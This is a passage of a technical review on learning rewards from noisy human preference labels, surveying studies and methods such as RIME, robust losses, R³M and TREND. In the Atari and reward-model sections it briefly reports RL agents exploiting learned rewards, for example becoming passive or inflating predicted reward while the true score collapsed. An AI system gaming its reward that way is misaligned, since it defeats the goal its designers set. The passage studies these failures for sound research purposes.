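In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to distinguish labeling mistakes from differences in the standards annotators applied. Their agents learned nine games from comparisons and expert demonstrations. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning supplied 3,400 or 6,800 labels per game. At 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours.

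The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by flipping scripted labels at various rates, and found that rates of 5 to 10% had little effect in most games. The label-cost formula also predicts a modest loss, since 6,800 labels with that many random errors are worth roughly 4,400 to 5,500 clean ones.

Montezuma's Revenge was the exception. Points are rare in this game, so in many pairs neither clip contains any, and the scripted annotator labels them a tie. The reward model has to learn nearly everything about scoring from the remaining labels, which is probably why errors among them do so much harm.

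Human labels gave clearly worse results than scripted ones in Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout and Pong, better results in Beamrider, and similar results in most of the other games. Accidental labeling errors seem too rare to explain the results in Breakout and Pong. In both games, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent therefore sometimes benefited from missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators rated clips lower when the character died. The game's score does not penalize deaths, and the agent became passive.

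These annotators were apparently trying to help. Ibarz and colleagues found that the annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but the resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The same kind of help had worked in Enduro. One difference may be that an agent that keeps approaching other cars will eventually pass them, while an agent can keep hitting a ball without scoring.

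In Pong, the agent needed very few scripted labels, but its score rose considerably when it received more human labels. Extra labels don't correct a difference between the annotators' standard and the game's, so annotators' mistakes or a shortage of useful labels must have caused part of the gap between human and scripted labels, unless it was luck, since there was again only one run. In Q\*bert, the reward learned from human labels failed to distinguish covering one tile from covering two within a short clip. Over 1,000 steps, however, it followed the game's score well, because the detail people had missed made little difference to the total.

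### Fifty people for every pair

For a much larger study, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries and had 50 of them judge each pair of clips. The Walker robot had to learn to stand, walk or run. Annotators could choose a clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label.

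Each task had ten rounds of labelling, 20,000 training steps apart. In each round, the crowd judged 200 pairs and the reward model trained on 100 of the usable ones, giving 1,000 labelled pairs per task. After the last round, at step 190,000, the policy trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels. The algorithm resembled PEBBLE but added a training objective that taught the reward model how the robot's movements unfold. Metcalf and colleagues also trained policies on labels from an error-free scripted annotator and averaged all results over ten runs.

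Taking the majority of 50 answers removes nearly all random slips. Even if each person pressed the wrong key 30% of the time, the wrong clip would get at least half the votes in well under 1% of pairs. Most of the remaining errors are ones that many people share. Collecting a single answer per pair would give noisier labels, and the study doesn't show how well a policy would learn from them.

#### After one round

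The robot had not trained on any task before the first round, so the crowd could judge the same 200 pairs for standing, walking and running. Metcalf and colleagues removed 27 pairs because most people could not tell which was better, then trained policies for 20,000 steps on several selections of 100 pairs. A score of 1 in the table means the policy earned as much reference reward as one trained directly on that reward for the same time.

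| Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Crowd, random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Crowd, pairs with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Crowd, pairs with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

With randomly chosen pairs, the crowd's labels did better than the scripted ones on all three tasks. (The score of 1.01 doesn't mean that the robot could run. At this stage, even a policy trained on the reference reward is a beginner.)

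The crowd's labels matched the scripted ones on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Some of the mismatches are ties rather than reversed preferences, because the crowd called some pairs a tie and the scripted annotator never did. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties are why the crowd's labels worked better. Most early clips show a robot flailing on the ground, so a tie is often more accurate than a preference. The scripted Equal annotator had a similar advantage on Quadruped.

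Agreement among the 50 people was poor in this round. Metcalf and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1, where 0 means people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed lowered the score on Stand and Walk, and the small gain on Run was within the variation between runs. The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task.

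Selecting pairs for high agreement probably reduces their variety. People agree when one clip is obviously better, and training on 100 obvious pairs may do little to improve the reward model's predictions on other pairs. The test was imprecise because only 173 pairs were usable, so the high-agreement and low-agreement sets of 100 shared 27 pairs. It also covers only the first round, when agreement was lowest.

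#### Over the whole of training

The crowd's early advantage soon disappeared. Policies trained on crowd labels and on scripted labels then earned nearly the same returns until the last round of labels, after which those trained on scripted labels improved much more.

| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to 190,000 | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
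| 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The gap is largest on Stand, which is the easiest of the three tasks for an agent that receives the reference reward. There, the policy trained on the crowd's labels hardly improved in the last 310,000 steps.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the comparisons becoming harder. As the robot improves, both clips in a pair look more like the target behaviour, until people can no longer tell which is closer to it. The scripted annotator still can, because it computes the exact rewards.

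Metcalf and colleagues' own measurements fit this explanation poorly. If the clips had become harder to tell apart, people should have disagreed more or called more ties. Instead, agreement (kappa) rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, and ties became slightly less common overall. The researchers also remark that the comparisons seem to have become easier.

The explanation fits some tasks better than others. On Walk and Run, ties became more common again for part of the later training, and on Walk, agreement between the crowd's labels and the scripted ones fell in the last two rounds. The crowd's labels reduced performance most on Stand, even though people called fewer and fewer ties there and their agreement with the scripted labels rose slightly towards the end.

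It seems more likely that people agreed with one another on a standard that differs from the reference reward. They may, for example, have preferred a pose that looks stable but earns less reward. They may also have judged walking loosely, since an image of the finished walking policy shows the robot with both feet off the ground, which is technically running. But the crowd's labels on Stand matched most of the scripted ones, so any difference in standard must have affected only a minority of pairs, but ones that mattered.

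The gap may also have arisen because labelling stopped. It opened at that point, and from then on nobody could correct the reward model as the robot reached new states. Ibarz and colleagues found that an agent trained on a frozen reward model can learn to exploit its mistakes. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the game's score collapsed, even though a scripted annotator had provided the labels. Metcalf and colleagues also suggest that the reward learned from the crowd generalised less well to behaviour nobody had judged. Measuring how much the lack of new labels contributed would require collecting human labels until the end of training.

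### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME, their label-filtering method, with five students from unrelated subjects who had no knowledge of robotics. The students labelled clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, knowing only that the robot should learn to do backflips. They supplied 100 labels in sessions of 10.

Nearly 40% of the human annotators' labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for backflips. RIME still learned from these labels to perform several backflips in a row and did much better than PEBBLE.

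This would be surprising if the errors were random. By the label-cost formula, 100 labels with 40% random errors are worth about 4 correct ones on near-tied pairs. Christiano and colleagues used 900 labels, which they provided themselves, to teach the same robot a backflip with an older algorithm. It seems very unlikely that four labels could be enough, even with a better algorithm.

The students' errors were therefore probably not spread evenly. Many may have been on pairs of clips in which the robot did nothing like a backflip, but the expert formula still gave one clip a slightly higher reward. Wrong labels on such pairs do little harm. Other errors may have come from students who had a different but reasonable idea of a good backflip. These are guesses, because the report of the experiment gives only the overall error rate.

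The measured rate of 40% is uncertain because it comes from only 100 labels, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%. The experiment compared two algorithms on the same students' labels. It shows that RIME made better use of them, but not how much better either algorithm would have done with an expert's labels.

### When most of the labels are "wrong"

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates of disagreement between human labels and the reference reward. The task, from the Adroit benchmark, is to turn a pen to a given orientation with a simulated hand. Human labels contradicted the reference reward in 60% of cases on pen-human, where the clips come from people steering the hand, and in 55% on pen-cloned, where they come partly from a program trained to imitate those people.

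Yang and colleagues treat these figures as noise and call the labels exceptionally noisy. To show the effect of such noise, they flipped scripted labels on Quadruped, and all the methods they tested performed worse as the share of flipped labels approached 50%. They conclude that the quality of the human labels is the main limit on their method's performance on the pen task.

Random mistakes can't produce an error rate of 60%, at least when every answer is a choice between two clips, because an annotator who pays no attention is still right half the time. To be wrong more often than that, an annotator has to be able to tell the clips apart to some extent and tend to prefer the ones that the reference reward ranks lower.

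The wrong labels could still be noise, for either of two technical reasons. One is chance. With only 100 labels, a person who guesses would be wrong on 60 or more about 3% of the time, and on 55 or more about 18% of the time. With 1,000 labels, guessing would almost never produce either rate. The other is ties, which the labels allow and the analysis doesn't discuss. If ties counted as contradictions, someone who picked at random among "A", "B" and "equal" would contradict a reward without ties two-thirds of the time, so a rate of 60% could come from people who were unsure or inattentive.

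The pen labels come from an earlier project, Preference Transformer (2023). *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes that project's labels as small batches of expert feedback, which makes carelessness less likely, and notes that they disagreed with scripted labels at a high rate. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the scripted labels may be the misleading ones, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues concluded.

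Competent annotators could contradict the reference reward more than half the time if a set has many pairs in which one clip starts with the pen almost in position and shows it slipping away, while the other starts with the pen far off and shows it coming closer. The first clip may well have the higher total reward, because the pen spends more time near its target, but most people would probably prefer the second, as the regret model of Knox and colleagues predicts.

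The policies trained on these labels did fairly well, which might seem to settle the matter in the annotators' favour.

| Method | Pen-human | Pen-cloned |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' method | 70 | 89 |
| DPPO | 76 | 75 |
| LiRE | 5 | 14 |

DPPO and LiRE are earlier preference-based methods. If 60% of the labels were really wrong, an agent that followed them should do worse than one trained on random labels, but two of the three methods achieved high reference returns.

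This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. When the recordings are good, an offline method can produce a good policy even from a wrong reward, by staying close to the recorded behaviour. Yang and colleagues run most of their experiments on other tasks to avoid this problem. For the pen task, their settings also include a term that rewards the policy for imitating the recordings. The high scores may therefore come from the skill of the people who steered the hand rather than from the annotators' labels. LiRE's low scores don't settle the question either, since Yang and colleagues attribute them to the way this method reuses segments.

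Showing the same pairs to several people would be a better test. Careless annotators would agree with one another no more often than chance, while annotators who shared a standard would agree with one another and still contradict the reference reward. People could also compare the finished policies, since they should prefer a policy that follows their standard even if its reference return is lower.

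### Crowds, experts and novices

Two projects with many annotators also suggest that human labels can be good enough to train on. In one, Yuan and colleagues published crowdsourced labels for 30 tasks, covering more than 15 million steps of behaviour, and found that policies trained on such labels were competitive with those trained on carefully designed rewards. They put the labels through two rounds of filtering before training, so the result is little evidence of how good unchecked crowd labels are.

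*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports a supplementary experiment that learned rewards from these crowdsourced labels. It suggests that the labels may mix several patterns of preference, which the algorithms it tested may have difficulty capturing. Two careful annotators with different standards could produce such a mix even if neither made a mistake.

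In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), 109 non-experts in 13 countries supplied 2,678 labels for a simulated kitchen task. The policy learned better from their labels than from scripted ones. The paper suggests that people gave more information than the simple reward function behind the scripted labels. The crowd's labels also gave better results than 1,670 labels from only four annotators. The paper takes this as a sign that more varied feedback does no harm, but the crowd supplied about 1,000 more labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. However, the method uses labels to guide the agent's exploration, so it should be less sensitive to wrong labels than a method that maximises a reward fitted to them.

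These studies show that people without special knowledge can supply useful labels, but not whether experts would supply better ones. Measuring that would require experts and novices to judge the same pairs. None of the studies above includes such a comparison, and they are extremely rare in work on control tasks and games.

Several studies come close to a controlled comparison of expert and novice annotators. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) reports 752 labels from 29 people, mostly experts in computer science and robotics, and 327 labels from one person who knew neither field, all collected through the same interface. But the groups differ in size and number of labels, and one novice can't represent novices in general. The paper also describes the two collections as separate datasets and doesn't indicate whether the pairs were the same.

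In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, one of the researchers labelled the clips for two robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, and contractors labelled the rest, so any difference in results could come from the tasks as easily as from the annotators. Cheng and colleagues compared novices with a formula written by experts, not with experts who watched the clips. An expert watching two clips of a failed backflip might well contradict the formula too.

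The missing experiment would need little labelling by the standards of the field. About 300 labels from each group would be enough to detect a difference between error rates of 20% and 30% four times out of five, if the errors are independent. At four seconds per answer, each group would need 20 minutes. Asking some of the questions twice would show how many of the errors are slips. In the study by Metcalf and colleagues, the crowd matched the scripted labels least often on Run, yet policies trained on the crowd's labels were about as good as the scripted ones after the first round. It would therefore be worth training policies on both sets of labels too, although this would take far more computing time.

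## Filtering wrong labels and using losses that tolerate them

A designer who can't find better annotators has to work with the existing labels, even if 10 to 40% of them are wrong. The designer can find the wrong labels and discard or reverse them, or keep every label and change the loss so that wrong ones have less effect on the learned reward. Most of these methods treat a label as suspect when the reward model gives it a low probability. But the reward model was trained on the same labels, so its probabilities are only partly independent of them.

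### Why an unexpected label is suspect

Suppose ten labels each compare a robot stepping upright with a robot lunging and falling, and two of them wrongly rank the lunge higher. No clip appears twice, so a large network could fit all ten labels by memorising details of the clips in the two wrong ones. Early in training, however, the eight correct labels usually outweigh the wrong ones because they all push the network towards a higher reward for uprightness. The wrong labels therefore have a high loss. Filters that follow this small-loss principle keep the labels with a low loss and drop the others before the network can memorise them.

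Let p be the model's probability for the label that the annotator gave, and suppose that the model is accurate and that errors are uniform at rate ε. The annotator gives that label correctly with probability (1 − ε)p and wrongly with probability ε(1 − p), so the label is more likely to be wrong than right if p is below ε. At an error rate of 20%, a label to which the model gives 5% has only a 17% chance of being right. But if the model is mistaken and an error-free annotator would choose either clip equally often, the same label has an 80% chance of being right.

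Cheng and colleagues base RIME on a related theorem. If the correct label on every pair has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives that label a probability of at least e^−ρ. This leaves at most 1 − e^−ρ for the wrong label, whose loss is then at least

−ln(1 − e^−ρ) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

The two ranges of loss do not overlap only if ρ is below ln 2 (about 0.69), which means the model already ranks every pair correctly. The theorem therefore gives RIME a sensible starting formula but no guarantee for a model that is still learning.

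### RIME step by step

In each labelling session, RIME adds the new labels to its store and filters the entire store again:

1. It calculates a lower threshold for the loss, −ln ρ + αρ + βs. Here ρ is the highest loss among the labels used in the previous update, and α is 0.5, as in the theorem.
2. The term βs allows for uncertainty. The number s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls steadily from 3 to 1 during training. New behaviour makes the losses vary more, which raises the threshold and protects correct labels on unfamiliar clips.
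3. RIME trains the reward model on the labels with a loss below the lower threshold.
4. It reverses labels with a loss above a second threshold, fixed at 3 ln 10, and trains on the reversed versions.
5. It leaves out the labels between the two thresholds, although they stay in the store and can return later.

With ρ = 0.1 and no uncertainty term, the lower threshold is 2.30 + 0.05 = 2.35, so RIME drops labels that the model assigns a probability below e^−2.35, or about 9.5%. With the uncertainty term and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the losses, the cutoff falls to about 6% when β is 1 and 2% when β is 3.

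The second threshold is about 6.9, so RIME reverses labels to which the reward model gives a probability below 0.1%. The model adds up rewards between −1 and 1 over 50 steps, so an average difference of only 0.14 per step is enough to make a label this unlikely.

ρ starts at infinity, so RIME drops no labels in the first session, but the filter later becomes much stricter. The lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on the button task, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. On the button task, RIME eventually kept almost exactly the labels that agreed with the reward model. Under the simple calculation above, a label with a probability of 40% is still right 61% of the time when 30% of labels are wrong, so a filter this strict also discards many correct labels.

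A filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start, and providing one is one purpose of RIME's warm start. During exploratory pre-training, Cheng and colleagues train the reward model to predict the exploration bonus, scaled between −1 and 1. They keep this reward model, the policy and the Q-function for the main training. The bonus doesn't depend on the task, so the reward model still has to learn the task from the labels.

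The table shows how RIME performed when Cheng and colleagues removed parts of it. The figures are returns on Walker and success rates on the button task, averaged over five runs.

| Parts in use | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button, 10% errors | Button, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Dropping and reversing | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
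| Warm start and reversing | 886 | 492 | 90% | 35% |
| Warm start and dropping | 842 | 693 | 97% | 51% |
| All three | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80% |

On Walker with 30% errors, neither the warm start nor the filter helps much alone, but together they raise the return from 431 to 741. Cheng and colleagues explain that a reward model with few labels can't at first distinguish wrong labels from right ones. On the button task, which had 20,000 labels instead of 1,000, the filter alone tripled the success rate. Reversing labels seems to bring a further gain over dropping them, but even the largest gain, from 51% to 80%, is less than twice its standard error.

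Cheng and colleagues also replaced the moving threshold with fixed ones from 0.5 to 1.3. With 30% of labels wrong on Walker, the best fixed threshold gave a return of 468, well below RIME's 741. On the button task, the best fixed threshold reached 65% compared with RIME's 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Losses that limit the influence of one label

With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the reward gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model gives the label. A wrong label therefore produces the largest gradient when the model is confident in the correct answer, and several alternative losses are designed to prevent this.

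Label smoothing makes the labels less extreme. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, a vote for segment A counts as 0.95 instead of 1, and a vote against it as 0.05 instead of 0. Pushing predictions ever closer to 0 or 1 then no longer keeps lowering the loss, so the model is less likely to give extreme rewards to occasional clips. But smoothing increases the distortion from random flips. If A is clearly better and 30% of the labels are wrong, A's share of the votes falls from 100% to 70%, and smoothing reduces the target further, to 68%.

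Mean absolute error replaces −ln p with 1 − p, so the loss of a single label can't exceed 1. For any prediction, the losses for the two possible labels add up to 1. If L is the expected loss with correct labels, uniform flips change it to

(1 − ε)L + ε(1 − L) = ε + (1 − 2ε)L

The same reward model minimises both expressions as long as ε is below one half, so with unlimited labels the flips do not change the learned reward. But minimising this loss does not recover the size of the reward gap. If people prefer A 60% of the time, mean absolute error is lowest when the model predicts A with 100% probability, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

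Truncated cross-entropy is a compromise between the two losses. The logarithm can be written as a series,

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

The first term alone is mean absolute error, and the full series is cross-entropy. Cheng and colleagues kept four terms, which limits the loss from any one label to about 2.1. The table compares how strongly a label affects the reward gap under each loss.

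| Model's probability for the label | Cross-entropy | Truncated cross-entropy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Under either alternative, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 1% has almost no influence. Both work like gradual filters, and they too reduce the influence of correct labels to which the model assigns a low probability.

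Cheng and colleagues added each of these losses to PEBBLE and compared them with RIME at an error rate of 30%. They also tested adaptive denoising training (ADT), a simple filter that drops the labels with the highest loss. The share it drops rises gradually to 30%.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
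| With mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| With truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| With ADT | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing made almost no difference, and Lee and colleagues had found only marginal gains from it in B-Pref. The other two losses helped on every task, though by very different amounts. Both filters had higher average scores than any of the losses on all four tasks.

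The case for RIME's more elaborate filter over ADT is weaker. The two perform about equally well on Quadruped and the button task, given standard deviations of more than 180 and 20 points respectively. RIME also had a warm start, which ADT lacked. Without it, RIME scored 457 on Walker and 65% on the button task, below ADT's 572 and 74%. But ADT also had an advantage, because the maximum share of labels it could drop happened to equal the true error rate, which RIME doesn't require.

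### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If a designer knows the rate of uniform errors, it is possible to undo their average effect without identifying any wrong label. Let ℓ(y) be the ordinary loss for the label y, and ℓ(1 − y) the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(1 − y)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the correct label is y. The annotator gives it with probability 1 − ε and gives the opposite label with probability ε. The average corrected loss is therefore

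{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(1 − y)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(1 − y) − εℓ(y)]} / (1 − 2ε)

The two terms with ℓ(1 − y) cancel. The coefficients of ℓ(y) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so the average is exactly ℓ(y), the error-free loss. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased.

For example, suppose the model gives the better segment in a pair a probability of 0.73. The ordinary loss is then 0.31 for the correct label and 1.31 for the wrong one. At an error rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Their average, weighted by 80% and 20%, is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for the correct label.

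The correction does the opposite of label smoothing. At an error rate of 20%, it has the same effect on training as changing the labels from 1 and 0 to 1.33 and −0.33. This stretches the flattened vote shares back to their true values but magnifies the chance variation in the labels by the same factor. On a pair with a single label, the loss has no minimum, because the model can always lower it by making its prediction more certain. A large network that sees each pair once could therefore memorise the labels even more readily than with the ordinary loss, unless early stopping or another form of regularisation prevents it.

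The result also depends on the assumed error rate. The table shows the fitted gaps when the true rate is 10% and labels are unlimited.

| Assumed error rate | Fitted gap for a true gap of 1 | Fitted gap for a true gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 2.22 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 1.44 | No finite value |

It seems safer to underestimate the annotator's error rate than to overestimate it. An underestimate leaves part of the distortion in place, but an overestimate exaggerates the reward gaps between segments. If the loss assumes 20% errors, the best-fitting gap is infinite once the true gap exceeds about 1.95, because the better segment then wins more often than a 20% error rate allows.

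Errors that depend on the pair cause more trouble. If an annotator always gets one kind of pair wrong, the correction treats those labels as mostly right and pushes the rewards within each such pair further apart in the wrong direction.

Robust DPO applies this corrected loss to language models. It is a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

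### A separate correction for each label

Instead of one error rate for all labels, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, estimate a correction for each label. Their method, R³M, adds a number δ to the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. If r is the reward of the segment that the annotator preferred minus the reward of the other segment, the probability of the label becomes

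1 / (1 + exp(−(r + δ)))

A large δ can explain a wrong label without any change in the rewards. To prevent the program from explaining every label this way, the loss includes a penalty of λ|δ|, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The best correction for the current reward model is

δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − r, 0)

With λ = 0.2, a label with r = 2 needs no correction. For a label with r = −3, the correction δ is 4.4, which raises the label's probability from 5% to 80% and reduces its pull on the reward gap from 0.95 to 0.2. In general, the pull is the same as with cross-entropy, but capped at λ. R³M therefore limits the influence of an unexpected label, whereas mean absolute error reduces it to almost nothing.

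The method assumes that wrong labels are rare. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be about as accurate as with clean labels if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total. A constant error rate of 20% violates this condition.

The proof also supports R³M less than it seems to, because it doesn't show that the corrections help. It sets the penalty weight so high that any correction would raise the penalty term by more than it lowers the loss. All the corrections are therefore zero, and the method reduces to ordinary cross-entropy with bounded rewards.

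The experiments are better evidence. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on labels from scripted annotators and divided each robot's return by the return from training on the reference reward. When the annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 0.5, R³M scored 0.85 on Ant and 0.65 on Hopper, compared with 0.67 and 0.41 for cross-entropy. R³M also did better in nearly all the other settings, although many differences were smaller than the standard deviations.

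One annotator in these experiments mislabeled the clearest pairs, those with the largest reward gaps. With 25% of the labels flipped in this way, both R³M and cross-entropy largely failed. R³M scored 0.21 on HalfCheetah, 0.26 on Ant and 0.16 on Hopper, while cross-entropy scored 0.09, 0.21 and 0.08.

Bukharin and colleagues also combined R³M with DPO and compared the trained language models with the model they started from. A judge model chose the R³M-trained model's response in 64% of dialogue tests, compared with 60% for plain DPO, and in 62% of summarisation tests, compared with 58%. R³M gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels. These shares depend on the penalty as well as the labels, so they are only rough estimates of the error rates.

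### Three reward models and a few demonstrations

A model that selects its own training labels may keep reinforcing its mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by training three reward models that select labels for one another. The first model picks the 60% of labels in each batch on which its loss is lowest, and the second trains on them. The second selects for the third, and the third for the first. The models start from different random weights and see the labels in different orders, so they should make partly different mistakes.

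TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The policy first learns to imitate them, instead of exploring as in PEBBLE, and keeps imitating them during the main training. The demonstrations make up half of the policy's training data at first and a quarter later.

With 40% of the labels flipped, TREND achieved success rates above 80% on three robot-arm tasks. In a test on the button task, PEBBLE failed completely. Selecting labels with three models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. Adding the demonstration to PEBBLE without selecting labels prevented total failure but still gave poor results.

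The demonstrations also limit where TREND is useful, because somebody must be able to perform the task at least once.

On the Hammer task with 40% errors, about 80% of the labels that TREND trained on were correct. Out of every 100 labels, TREND keeps 60, of which about 48 are correct and 12 wrong, and discards about 12 correct labels and 28 wrong ones. By the label-cost formula, 100 labels on near-tied pairs are equivalent to 4 clean labels before filtering and about 22 after. The improvement is probably smaller in practice, because the wrong labels that pass the filter are those that agree with the reward models rather than a random selection.

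Huang and colleagues also tested TREND on labels from a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a drawer-opening task, 36% of its labels were wrong. The success rate was about 20% without correction, 40% with one demonstration and 90% with TREND. On two other tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

### Methods that do not judge single labels

Some methods make the reward less sensitive to wrong labels without deciding which ones are wrong. Heo and colleagues designed mixing corrupted preferences (MCP), which creates new training examples by blending existing ones. For example, blending a pair labeled 1 with a pair labeled 0, at weights of 70% and 30%, gives an example labeled 0.7. If the second pair should have been labeled 1, the blended label is off by 0.3, while the original label was off by 1.

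MCP relies on wrong labels being scattered among correct ones. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that blending labels also spreads the errors. When 20% of labels are wrong, 36% of two-label blends contain at least one wrong label. The average error stays the same, so MCP may discourage memorising but doesn't undo the shrinking of reward gaps.

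Xie and colleagues' own method starts with a large set of possible reward functions and uses each label to eliminate those that rank the pair differently from the annotator. It selects pairs on which the remaining functions disagree, so that either answer eliminates some of them. If every label is correct, the true reward function stays in the set, but a single wrong label removes it permanently.

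To prevent this, the designer sets a limit on the share of wrong labels in a batch. With batches of 10 and a limit of 20%, a reward function is kept if it agrees with at least 8 of the labels. The designer doesn't have to assume which labels are wrong or why. Xie and colleagues report that the method matched or beat existing methods on simulated control tasks when all labels were correct and did much better when many were wrong.

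The limit has to be well above the average error rate. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of 10 contains more than two wrong labels about 32% of the time. A limit of 20% would therefore almost certainly eliminate the true reward function within ten batches, although similar ones might survive. A limit of 50% lowers that chance to about 6%, but each batch then eliminates far fewer reward functions, so the program needs more labels.

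*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) does not use the Bradley–Terry model. Its method, SARA, puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another. A neural network learns to encode groups of clips as vectors, so that random groups have similar vectors if they come from the same set and different vectors if they don't. The reward at each moment is the similarity between the vector for the agent's behaviour so far and the vector for the whole preferred set.

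SARA assumes that the preferred clips have something in common despite the wrong labels. At an error rate of 20%, four-fifths of the clips in the preferred set belong there. At 40% only three-fifths do, and at 50% the preferred and non-preferred sets don't differ.

Rajaram and colleagues added random errors to human labels and trained policies from fixed recordings. SARA's returns stayed about the same between 0% and 20% added errors, while competing methods lost up to 73% on some datasets. At 40%, all the methods did worse. Across 24 combinations of task and condition, SARA's advantage over each competitor was statistically significant. These results can't be compared with RIME's, because RIME collects new labels during training and is hard to adapt to fixed recordings.

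Separating the pairs also loses information. A mediocre clip counts as fully preferred if the annotator compared it only with bad clips, and as fully rejected if the annotator compared it only with excellent ones. This matters less if the annotator compares each type of behaviour with many others.

### When the model is wrong and the annotator is right

The filters work worst when the reward model has learned something false. Suppose the model learned from early clips of a walking robot that speed matters and posture doesn't. An annotator now correctly prefers a slow, upright walk to a fast fall, and the model gives this label a probability of 5%. With RIME's threshold from the example above, the filter drops the label. If the probability is even lower, RIME may reverse the label and train on the wrong answer. If a careless annotator prefers the fall instead, the model gives that label a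 probability of 95%, and the filter keeps it.

The adversarial noise of Li and colleagues tests this weakness directly because its wrong labels match the model's predictions. RIME did worse with these errors than with uniform ones at all four error rates on HalfCheetah and at three of the four on Quadruped. It did better with them at all four rates on Walker, for example with a return of 822 instead of 633 at an error rate of 20%.

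A wrong label that agrees with the model does harm mainly by replacing the right label, which would have corrected the model's mistake. The wrong label itself changes the model little. If the model gives the labeled preference a probability of 95%, the gradient on the reward difference is only 0.05. A model that already ranks most pairs correctly makes few mistakes that wrong labels could leave uncorrected, and those are mainly on near-ties. This may be why Walker was less affected, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how often the model was right on each task.

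Two other experiments are consistent with this weakness. On Hammer with 40% errors, Huang and colleagues found that reward models that selected their own labels did better than PEBBLE but worse than models that selected labels for one another. Bukharin and colleagues tested a filter that trained a language model on all the labels, then kept only those that the model clearly favoured. The filter raised the win rate from 58% to 63% on summarisation but lowered it from 60% to 55% on dialogue. R³M had corrected very few dialogue labels, so the filter may have removed mostly good ones.

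*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu et al.) first trains a model on a subset of labels filtered by consensus, then uses it to relabel the conflicting pairs. This should give a better starting point, but an error that passes the consensus test can still spread to the new labels.

The loss corrected with a known error rate avoids the problem because it treats each label the same way whatever the model predicts. R³M avoids part of the problem by leaving every unexpected label some influence. RIME filters all its stored labels again in each session, so a dropped label can return, but only if other labels have changed the model first.

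Evidence from outside the model would help more. TREND's demonstrations provide some, and asking an annotator again about a suspect pair would provide more. At an error rate of 20%, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 5% has a 17% chance of being right. If the annotator independently gives the same answer a second time, the chance rises to 46%, and after a third time to 77%. Repeating the question only helps against random slips. Finding errors that an annotator makes consistently requires a second annotator.

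## Learning from several experts of unequal quality

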